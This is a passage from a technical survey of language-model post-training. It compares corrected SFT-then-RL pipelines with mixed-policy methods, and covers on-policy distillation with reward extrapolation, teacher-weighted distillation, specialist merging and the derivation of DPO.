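| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| verl, a separate framework | 53.8% |

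The close match with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, is good evidence that the repaired code works correctly.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baselines' scores. Early versions of verl also had the averaging bug, which Limozin and colleagues fixed before rerunning LUFFY and ReLIFT. The averaging bug changed SFT scores by less than one point, so it probably explains little of the difference.

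Poor training settings can also weaken a baseline. The SRFT paper trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of LUFFY's and a batch size twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% on these six tests when they reran SFT with the SRFT paper's settings, and 53.8% with their own SFT. SRFT's lead over SFT is 7.6 points when measured against the rerun, but only 2.1 against their own SFT.

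The cause of the HPT paper's low baseline is less certain because the paper hardly describes its SFT setup. On the five mathematics sets in the bug test, that baseline averaged 46.6%, while Limozin and colleagues' SFT averaged 49.3% with both bugs and 54.8% without them. If the HPT baseline had both bugs, they would account for about two thirds of the gap between it and the bug-free SFT.

### Scores after the corrections

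Limozin and colleagues then ran the full two-stage pipeline on the 46,000 problems and demonstrations used for the mixed-policy methods. They trained with SFT for three passes over the data, followed by 500 steps of GRPO without a KL term. The last column below adds MMLU-Pro to the two science sets:

| Method (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% |
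| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| SRFT, published | 53.2% | 62.5% |
| HPT, published | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1% | 57.8% |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3% | 58.0% |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8% | 56.2% |

The pipeline beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points in mathematics. Corrected SFT alone came within about a point of SRFT and HPT. On GPQA-Diamond, SFT alone scored 24.6%, close to the 25% or so expected from guessing, but reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%. On the two science sets that Lv and colleagues used, the corrected pipeline averaged 62.3%, the same as HPT.

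The gap was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less mathematics in its training data. Over five mathematics test sets, SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7%, while SFT alone averaged 33.9%. The best mixed-policy method, HPT, averaged 21.5%, and the others averaged between 14.4% and 17.0%.

The bugs may not explain all of the Llama result. The SFT baseline that Lv and colleagues took from the LUFFY paper averages 7.1% on the same five sets, so the new SFT run scored almost five times as high. But Limozin and colleagues did not test the bugs separately on Llama. They also used a longer prompt template, which earlier researchers had avoided because they found that Llama could not follow it. Limozin and colleagues suspect that faulty SFT caused that problem too.

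### The cost of the two pipelines

The 500-step pipeline is not cheap, so Limozin and colleagues also tested a version with only 50 reinforcement learning steps and a learning rate five times higher. It averaged 55.6% in mathematics, 1.4 points below the full version and still 2.4 points above SRFT. On science and general knowledge it reached 59.2%. They estimated the total arithmetic for training in floating-point operations (FLOPs):

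| Method | Training FLOPs (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 3.63 |
| LUFFY | 6.65 |
| ReLIFT | 8.76 |

SFT accounts for two thirds of the short pipeline's compute. By the same formula, the 500-step pipeline needs about 14 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly twice as many as LUFFY. The short pipeline's score of 55.6% is therefore the fairer comparison with LUFFY and ReLIFT, and it is still higher than both of theirs. There are no compute estimates for SRFT, HPT or Prefix-RFT.

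The short pipeline may save more time than these figures show, because the model has to generate rollouts one token at a time. The pipeline generates 51,200 rollouts, compared with 448,000 for LUFFY. Its rollouts are almost twice as long, but LUFFY still generates more than four times as many tokens.

### Why imitation first may work better

Limozin and colleagues argue that SFT makes the model succeed often enough to give reinforcement learning a useful signal from the first step. After SFT, the average training reward started above 80% for Qwen and at about 60% for Llama. On Llama, neither LUFFY nor ReLIFT passed 30% in 500 steps. A mixed-policy method has to teach the model mathematics and refine its answers at the same time, and early in training most of its rollouts fail.

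This explanation fits Llama well. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 60%, 98% do. A shortage of such groups was less of a problem for Qwen, whose base model averaged 19.3% on Lv and colleagues' mathematics tests. If it solved every training question at that rate, 82% of groups would contain both outcomes, close to the 83% expected at a success rate of 80%. Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers both shares, but the shortage is probably not the main reason for the gap on Qwen. Corrected SFT also beat the LUFFY rerun by 5.9 points before any reinforcement learning.

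The amount of imitation may also matter. The SFT stage trains on 138,000 demonstrations, counting repeats. LUFFY trains on 64,000, with less weight on unlikely tokens, and ReLIFT trains on about 8,800.

The learning rates also differ. Limozin and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the full reinforcement learning stage. HPT used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of update, so its SFT learning rate was a tenth of the pipeline's. Part of the pipeline's advantage could therefore come from stronger imitation rather than the order of the stages. A mixed-policy method with more demonstrations and a separate learning rate for them might close some of the gap.

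### Limits of the correction

Limozin and colleagues tested only two base models and trained them only on mathematics. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and copied the other three methods' scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY rerun scored 3.8 points below the published result, a gap as large as the pipeline's lead over SRFT. The pipeline would still lead if they had used LUFFY's published score, but differences of a few points between separately run methods are not very reliable.

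SRFT still leads by 2.6 points on science and general knowledge. Its score is hard to verify because Lv and colleagues found no public code and had to write their own version. Their version averaged 58.7% on the two science sets, compared with 65.9% for the published SRFT scores.

In these comparisons, the mixed-policy methods all started from a base model because they were meant to replace the separate SFT stage. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that applying one to a model that has already been through good SFT might bring further gains. Their results undermine the published claim that one mixed stage works better than SFT followed by RL, but they do not show whether demonstrations would still be useful during the RL stage.

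### Later comparisons

Two later papers again report that mixing works better, but both compare it with weak two-stage baselines. In October 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported 49.1% in mathematics for MOER, their prefix method, and 48.2% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Six months earlier, Limozin and colleagues had reached 57.0% with the two-stage pipeline, using the same base model and training data, but Zhong and colleagues did not cite that result. Their averages for SFT, reinforcement learning and the sum of the two losses are identical to those in the LUFFY paper, so they probably copied them from there. If so, the SFT figure (44.1%) comes from the faulty OpenRLHF setup. In their own reruns, LUFFY and ReLIFT beat even this weak pipeline by only 0.2 and 0.4 points.

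Hu and colleagues found a larger difference in May 2026. On AMC, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 58.4%, while their noise-based method, GAC, scored 67.2%. HPT, LUFFY, SRFT and CHORD scored between 61.8% and 63.4%. All the methods used the same 5,000 demonstrations and the same number of training tokens.

Hu and colleagues used about a ninth as many demonstrations as Limozin and colleagues. At the stated batch size, their SFT stage made only about 230 updates, compared with about 2,150 in the corrected pipeline. The DeepSpeed bug probably did not affect this comparison, since Hu and colleagues' timing tests used a different memory-saving tool. Their result may mean that mixing helps when demonstrations are scarce, but it does not show that mixing beats a pipeline with a thorough SFT stage.

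The strongest later evidence for mixing comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied different fine-tuning methods to checkpoints saved along the way. Their main experiments used school-level word problems with one demonstration per question. Their baselines look sound because they ran both SFT and reinforcement learning in verl until the results stopped improving. They also cite Limozin and colleagues' warning about weak SFT baselines.

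The mixed method computes one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of demonstrations, then applies their average. Each objective has its own optimiser, so the size of one set of gradients does not affect the step size for the other. At every checkpoint, the mixed method had the highest pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, ahead of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But its pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, was lower than that of either SFT or reinforcement learning alone, so the abstract's claim that the method wins "across metrics" overstates the result.

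Limozin and colleagues measured single-attempt accuracy, so the two studies do not conflict. A two-stage pipeline may get the first answer right more often, while mixing may preserve a wider range of solutions. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Lv and colleagues found that HPT had the highest overall success rate within 1,024 attempts.

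Zhong and colleagues saw a smaller effect on the 2025 AIME. Within 256 attempts, MOER and LUFFY each solved 66.7% of the problems and SFT solved 60.5%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. This comparison did not include the two-stage pipeline.

### The choice of demonstrations

Demonstrations can also provide a wider range of solutions. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions for SFT, about 23 per question, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 than either reinforcement learning alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after this SFT gave the best pass@1.

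Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested the effect of varied demonstrations while keeping their number fixed. They described each correct solution by the order and type of its reasoning steps, and selected two sets from the same pool, one with solutions that were far apart by this measure and one with solutions that were close together. After the same reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles that OLMo3-7B solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher if its SFT had used the varied set. The puzzles were of types that appeared in reinforcement learning but not in SFT.

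They propose that varied demonstrations give reinforcement learning more groups with both successes and failures. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions produced such groups on 54.7% of 64 sampled mathematics questions, and the other model on 46.9%, a difference of only five questions. The first model did so despite slightly lower average accuracy. The puzzle result comes from single runs, and it probably exaggerates the benefit over ordinary data because the comparison used solutions deliberately chosen to be very similar. But the selection method also beat random selection on three public collections of demonstrations.

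Choosing varied solutions helped even when a single model wrote them all, improving the average success rate within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks. Developers may therefore be able to improve the two-stage pipeline by changing only which demonstrations they select. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this selection would help mixed-policy methods.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT alone to study the effects of the source and number of demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. With one correct solution per question, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. SFT transferred better when the solutions came from a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning than when they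 came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% from the first model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data to match what reinforcement learning had used. With about 39,000 correct solutions, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match the total number of rollouts, SFT performed as well as reinforcement learning. With the larger dataset, a 90:10 mixture of the two sources did better than reinforcement learning. They suggest that the incorrect solutions helped because many of their intermediate steps were still right.

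Hou and colleagues ran SFT in Llama-Factory, which still had the loss-averaging bug in April 2026. The bug would more likely have lowered the SFT scores than raised them, so it does not undermine the finding that SFT can catch up. However, 90% of the data in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly copying the results of that training.

Some of the transfer scores may also reflect answer formatting more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

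## Using a teacher model together with rewards

A stronger "teacher" model can write demonstrations for a student model. If the developer has access to the teacher's next-token probabilities, the teacher can also score text that the student wrote. On-policy distillation trains on these scores alone, and several newer methods combine them with a task reward. Whether the reward adds anything depends partly on how developers produced the teacher.

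### One training step

On-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the finished response and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training code computes an advantage for each token, Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ|hₜ) − log π(yₜ|hₜ), where π_T is the teacher.
4. The code multiplies each token's score by its advantage, as in any policy gradient, and updates the student.

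Suppose the toy student generates AB. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.8 to the A and 0.1 to the B, while the student assigns 0.5 to each. The advantages are therefore +0.47 for the A and −1.61 for the B, so the update makes an initial A more likely and a B after it less likely. A pass-or-fail reward would have given both tokens the same weight.

The resulting update is the sampled gradient of the token-level reverse KL to the teacher, with the discount γ set to 0. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, note that an existing reinforcement learning library needs only a new advantage formula to implement it. They keep each teacher on a separate server, which scores finished responses while the student is still generating others, and they report that this scoring adds almost no time.

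### Distillation as reinforcement learning with λ = 1

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a special case of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Their derivation brings in a third model, the reference π_ref, which can be the student's starting point. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log π_T(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

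= E[log(π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The last line is the reverse-KL objective with λ = 1 and an implicit reward of log(π_T/π_ref). For a full response, this reward is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own reward term.

The reference cancels out, so the identity holds for any reference and any teacher, including a bad one. The implicit reward becomes informative when the teacher came from the reference through reinforcement learning. If the teacher is the exact optimum for a reward r with KL weight β, then

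log(π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z.

The implicit reward is then the original reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant for each prompt. Suppose a developer had trained the toy student to write BB, with its starting point as the anchor and a reward weight of ln 9. The optimal policy writes BB with probability 0.75 and each other response with probability 0.083. With this policy as the teacher, the implicit reward is 1.10 for BB and −1.10 for the others. The difference, 2.20, is ln 9, the same as the reward weight. Real teachers are rarely exact optima, and developers often train them without a KL term, so the log-ratio only approximates the reward.

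### Going past the teacher

Once distillation has this form, its reward weight no longer has to be 1. Yang and colleagues maximise

λ E[log(π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which has the optimum π* ∝ π_T^λ π_ref^(1−λ). At λ = 0 this is the reference, and at λ = 1 it is the teacher. Values in between blend the two, much as averaging their logits would. Above 1, the policy moves further in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. The table gives the probability of BB at the optimum for two teachers, with the untrained student as the reference:

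| λ | Teacher trained to write BB | Original toy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.100 |
| 1.25 | 0.839 | 0.069 |
| 1.5 | 0.900 | 0.045 |

For the teacher trained on the reward, λ = 1.25 gives the same policy as repeating its reinforcement learning with β reduced by a fifth, but without scoring any more answers. The original toy teacher favors AA for reasons unrelated to the reward, and extrapolation also exaggerates that bias.

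In code, the advantage of each token becomes

Aₜ = log π_T − log π + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π_ref),

with all three probabilities taken at the sampled token. (The published formula has the signs reversed, as for a loss.)

Yang and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained one copy on mathematics and another on programming with GRPO. They then distilled these specialists back into the original model, first separately and then together. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks:

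| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| One teacher, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| One teacher, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| Both teachers, SFT on their responses | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Both teachers, λ = 1 | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| Both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

The extrapolated student reached 48.0% on mathematics in 50 steps, while another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so longer training of the teacher did not account for the gain. With λ between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and response length were between those of the reference model and the teacher. Training at λ = 1.5 could become unstable. A simpler method, which averages the specialists' weights and extends the change from the original model, did slightly better on programming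 (62.6%) and worse on mathematics (45.0%).

Extrapolation also helped with a much larger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that averaged 59.7% on mathematics. Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 improved the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3% and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1% to 25.4%. The choice of reference model matters here. If it is the student's starting point, the log-ratio mixes what the teacher learned from its rewards with every other difference between the large model and the small one. Using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning removes those other differences. This improved results in a smaller test, but it requires access to that checkpoint and running an additional model.

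Using the same λ at every position can overshoot, because the log-ratio it multiplies varies greatly between positions. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it one in a billion. The extrapolated target gives this token a probability of about 3% at λ = 1.25, but 50% at λ = 1.5. *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) therefore limits the KL between the target and the teacher at every position. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep this token below 4%, whatever probability the reference gave it.

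The method averaged 47.2% on three competition sets when distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter base model, compared with 27.6% for ordinary on-policy distillation. The method also changes the direction of extrapolation and uses forward KL, so the limit may explain only part of the gain.

### Does it matter who writes the text?

In the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, SFT on the teacher's responses brought the 4-billion-parameter student to only 35.1%, well below on-policy distillation. The usual explanation is that errors compound. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability ε at each token and never recovers. Over H tokens, it spends an average of about εH²/2 tokens off course. With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is about 50 tokens. If it recovered after a single token, the average would be εH, or 0.1.

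DAgger was designed to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. It keeps all the expert's labels and retrains on them in every round, whereas on-policy distillation discards each batch after use. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites this line of work as a reason not to fine-tune on the teachers' own responses.

Foster, Block and Misra's 2024 result, introduced in the background section, counters this argument. The classical analysis starts from a given error at each step and derives how it accumulates. The logarithmic loss, however, is a sum over the whole response, so minimising it directly controls the distribution of whole responses. If a student reproduces a deterministic expert's entire response 90% of the time, its pass rate on a pass-or-fail reward can be at most 10 percentage points below the expert's, however long the response is. The result assumes that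 the student can represent the expert, so it applies less well when a small student learns from a large teacher.

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested how the source of the training text affects distillation, separately from other factors. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They varied the text source, the direction of the token-level KL and the learning rate independently, with three seeds for each combination.

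The best average accuracy was 72% with text from the student and 73% with text from the teacher. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% in every combination, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL did better on the student's own text than on the teacher's. The gradients derived earlier suggest that this is because teacher-written text leads to more positions where the student rarely predicts the right next token, and reverse KL gives such tokens very small updates.

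The learning rate also affected how much the students forgot far more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Training on the student's text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle under both directions of KL, but the advantage did not reliably last after later reinforcement learning. SFT's poor score in Yang and colleagues' comparison may therefore be due as much to its loss or settings as to its use of the teacher's text.

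### Adding a task reward

On-policy distillation never checks whether an answer is right. When the toy student writes BB, the original teacher's advantages are −0.92 and 0, so the update makes the only correct response less likely. The simplest remedy is to add an outcome advantage:

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ|hₜ) − log π(yₜ|hₜ) + λ A(y),

where A(y) is the reward of the whole rollout minus a baseline. With a baseline of 0.25, BB has an outcome advantage of 0.75, so λ must exceed 1.22 before this rollout makes an initial B more likely.

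KDRL, a method from 2025, instead adds a distillation loss to the GRPO loss. If the distillation loss is k2 and the rollouts are fresh, adding it gives the same gradient as adding a log-ratio to the advantage. The two designs then differ mainly in what they clip or normalise. Both follow the combined objective with the teacher as the reference, except that they ignore the KL at later tokens.

It is not always clear which developers add the reward. Upstage contrasts its reward-free method with earlier recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi, the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash, implying that they all used an outcome reward. Upstage also includes *MOPD* in this comparison, but the loss in that paper contains only the teacher's log-ratio, clipped to between −5 and 5.

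Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, compared KDRL with its two ingredients. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, and trained on Open-Thoughts, a collection of reasoning problems:

| Method | Open-Thoughts | AIME 2024 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.6% | 14.7% | 40.1% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 22.3% | 51.4% |
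| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 73.2% | 32.1% | 61.8% |
| KDRL | 72.8% | 25.0% | 55.8% |
| AOPD | 78.4% | 35.0% | 65.1% |

KDRL beat GRPO but did worse than distillation alone on all three sets. A different weight on the reward might have changed the ranking. AOPD, Sabbaghi and colleagues' own method, uses the reward to decide when the student should follow the teacher.

### Following the teacher only where it helps

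When a problem has two valid approaches, the teacher may prefer one that the student cannot yet complete reliably. Suppose this approach always works for the teacher but only 10% of the time for the student, while the other works half the time for both. Each small step towards the teacher's choice then lowers the student's success rate, until the student learns to finish that approach.

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that adding a reward does not always prevent this. For any fixed weight on forward-KL distillation, they construct a two-step task in which the teacher is better than the student, but a small update on the combined objective reduces the student's reward.

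They also tested the effect of single teacher tokens. In each of 512 student responses, they replaced one token with the teacher's top choice at the position where the two models disagreed most, then let the student finish. The swap turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. For swaps at random positions, the shares were 6.9% and 8.0%. They did not test swapping in tokens that the teacher did not prefer, so some of these changes may come simply from disturbing the response.

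AOPD weights each of the teacher's possible tokens by its effect on the student's success. Let Q(h, a) be the student's expected reward if it writes token a after prefix h and then finishes the response itself, and let V(h) be the average of Q over the student's own choices. At prefixes from the student's rollouts, AOPD maximises

Σₐ π_T(a|h) (Q(h, a) − V(h)) log π(a|h),

with the weights treated as constants. Without the middle factor, this would be forward-KL distillation. At the first toy token, Q is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and V is 0.25. The original teacher's probabilities then give A a weight of 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.20 and B a weight of 0.2 × 0.25 = +0.05. Both weights push the student towards B, whereas plain distillation pushes it towards A.

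Measuring Q for every token would require many extra rollouts. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid them with an estimate based on the reward of an ordinary rollout:

A(y) [w log π(yₜ|hₜ) − Σₐ π_T(a|hₜ) log π(a|hₜ)], with w = π_T(yₜ|hₜ)/π(yₜ|hₜ).

The ratio w converts an average over the student's tokens into one over the teacher's. On average, the first term contributes Q minus the baseline and the second subtracts V minus the baseline, which leaves the advantage, Q minus V. After a success, the update reinforces the student's token, more strongly if the teacher also gives it a high probability, and suppresses the alternatives that are likely under the teacher. After a failure, it does the reverse. The method caps w at 4 to limit noise.

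The method gives up one strength of distillation, because the teacher's signal disappears whenever every rollout in a group fails.

AOPD can also use the student as its own teacher by showing it the reference solution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 52.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.7% for ordinary self-distillation and 30.6% for GRPO. Results elsewhere were less consistent. On 50 biology questions, the method lowered one model's score from 36% to 32%, a difference of two questions. The distillation baselines sampled their rollouts with different settings from AOPD, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

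### Merging specialists without a reward

Several large models released in 2026 use distillation to combine specialists. In the usual pipeline, as Ma and colleagues describe it, developers fine-tune a general model, train a separate copy for each domain with reinforcement learning, and then distill all the copies back into the general model. During distillation, each prompt goes to the teacher for its domain. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use this method, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash use SFT on the specialists' responses.

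Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with seven teachers. Its developers turned off answer grading during distillation and trained only on the log-ratio of each sampled token, with one rollout per prompt. Solar Open 2, Upstage's 250-billion-parameter model, has twelve teachers and computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, also without an outcome reward.

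Upstage's main reason for leaving out the reward is that each specialist teacher has already been through reinforcement learning, so the reward is implicit in its probabilities and adding it again would be largely redundant. Distillation also needs only one rollout per prompt, whereas a group-relative advantage needs several, so the same number of rollouts can cover more prompts. There is also no λ to tune and no reward for the student to exploit. Upstage accepts that a reward might have helped the student surpass its teachers, but says the goal was to match them.

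Yang and colleagues' identity supports this reasoning when each teacher is close to the optimum for its reward. The reasoning is weaker where the teacher still makes mistakes, since the student copies those too. It also applies less directly to Motif 3's software engineering teacher, which Motif Technologies trained with SFT, though on solutions that had passed their tests. Upstage reports stable training, but that does not show whether a reward would have improved the model.

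Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled test of distillation without a reward. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On a scale where 0 is the general model's performance and 1 is the specialists', distillation reached 0.94. Joint reinforcement learning on all three domains reached 0.88, the better of two weight-merging methods reached 0.86, SFT on the specialists' responses reached 0.82, and reinforcement learning on one domain after another reached 0.78.

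Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash matched or exceeded its teachers on five of seven benchmarks after distillation. If Upstage is right that Xiaomi's recipe included an outcome reward, some of that performance may come from the reward rather than from distillation.

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, about where it had been before distillation. With a loss over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The outside teacher's initial KL divergence from the student was almost five times the specialist's. Yang and colleagues got large gains from an outside teacher, so the teacher and student don't have to share an origin, but sharing one seems to make training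 much safer.

### Cheaper alternatives

Xie and colleagues argue that much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from poorly tuned baselines, an echo of the problems with SFT in the mixed-policy comparisons. They trained specialists from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and gave every distillation method its own search over learning rates. The offline methods needed rates about five times as high as the on-policy ones, so a shared rate would have handicapped one side. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method recovered:

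| Method | Mathematics, instructions and database queries | Three agent tasks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct teacher responses | 98.2% | 99.0% | 26 and 18 |
| Forward KL on the same responses | 97.3% | 97.6% | – |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | 99.3% | 383 and 416 |
| Weight merging | 98.9% | 99.0% | no training |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 102.3% | 100.3% | – |

The four distillation methods tested, including a hybrid not shown here, scored within 4.6 points of one another for every model and task set. On-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as SFT, mostly because the student has to keep generating text. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' responses, which a developer can generate once and reuse in many SFT runs.

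Two choices made SFT competitive. The learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and keeping only the teachers' successful responses raised its recovery by 6.5 to 7 points. This filtering uses the task reward, so filtered SFT receives information that on-policy distillation can do without, since filtering helped the on-policy methods by at most 1.6 points.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons of on-policy distillation and SFT, using better-tuned SFT. Distillation's leads shrank from 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1. In three reruns they chose settings on the same benchmarks they reported, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that the leads shrank.

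Weight merging adds up the specialists' changes to the original model's weights. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing how much of each change to include still requires testing. Merging recovered 99% of the improvement at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 1.7 billion. It worked less well when the specialists had overlapping skills.

The methods gave different results when the teacher was larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, SFT recovered 99.3% of the improvement on the agent tasks and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A developer who also cares about other tasks could therefore still prefer on-policy distillation, despite its smaller improvement on the agent tasks.

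### Performance outside the training tasks

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that a student can match its teachers on the training tasks but score lower on other tasks than it did before training. They trained Qwen3-8B as the student on three sets of mathematics problems. Across single-teacher and multi-teacher runs, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training data, but scored 2% to 16% below the original model on harder competition problems.

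Part of this loss came from the specialist teachers, which had lost an average of 11.4 points on the harder sets through reinforcement learning. The students distilled from them lost 8.6 points. Multi-teacher distillation lost 11.2 points, and joint reinforcement learning lost 15.7. Distillation therefore did better than the reinforcement learning methods but worse than the original model.

Wang and colleagues chose the harder benchmarks in a way that made some loss unavoidable. They counted a benchmark as close to the training data only if all three specialist teachers kept more than 97% of the original score on it, so on every remaining benchmark, at least one teacher had got worse. This does not explain why the student finished 3.7% below its starting point when it learned from Qwen3-32B, an outside teacher that outperformed it on most tests, including the hard ones.

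A small synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids the selection problem. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations to produce a teacher. The distilled student improved 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems with 15 to 17.

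Combining skills was even harder. A student model that learned programming from one teacher and long-document skills from another improved on tests of each skill, but not on programming tasks with long documents. Across three such pairs, students scored 18% to 24% below the better teacher on tasks that required both skills. Wang and colleagues eliminated the drop in performance on harder problems only when they improved the teacher and broadened the training data together.

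## How the combined objective relates to preference-based methods

Many developers have no program that can check answers but have preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Developers usually train a reward model to agree with the labels, then run reinforcement learning on that reward with a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, follows from the formula for the reverse-KL optimum.

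### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but preference labels depend only on differences in reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such labels, a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

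Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. Replacing π* with the policy in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

L(DPO) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))].

In the toy example with the teacher as reference and λ = ln 9, the optimum gives BB a probability of 0.50 and AA 0.40, while the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.72. The log-ratios of the optimum's probability to the teacher's for BB and AA differ by ln 5 − ln(0.40/0.72) = ln 9. This is λ times the reward gap of 1, so multiplying by β = 1/λ recovers the gap. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer BB to AA in σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons. With enough such labels, DPO would reach the same ratio between BB and AA as the reward-based objective, without using reward values.

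The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β w (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)),

where w is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering. It starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if they left w out. Apart from this weight, the update has the same direction as a policy gradient from two rollouts, one correct and one wrong, with a leave-one-out baseline. The main difference is that DPO does not need the current policy to have written the responses.

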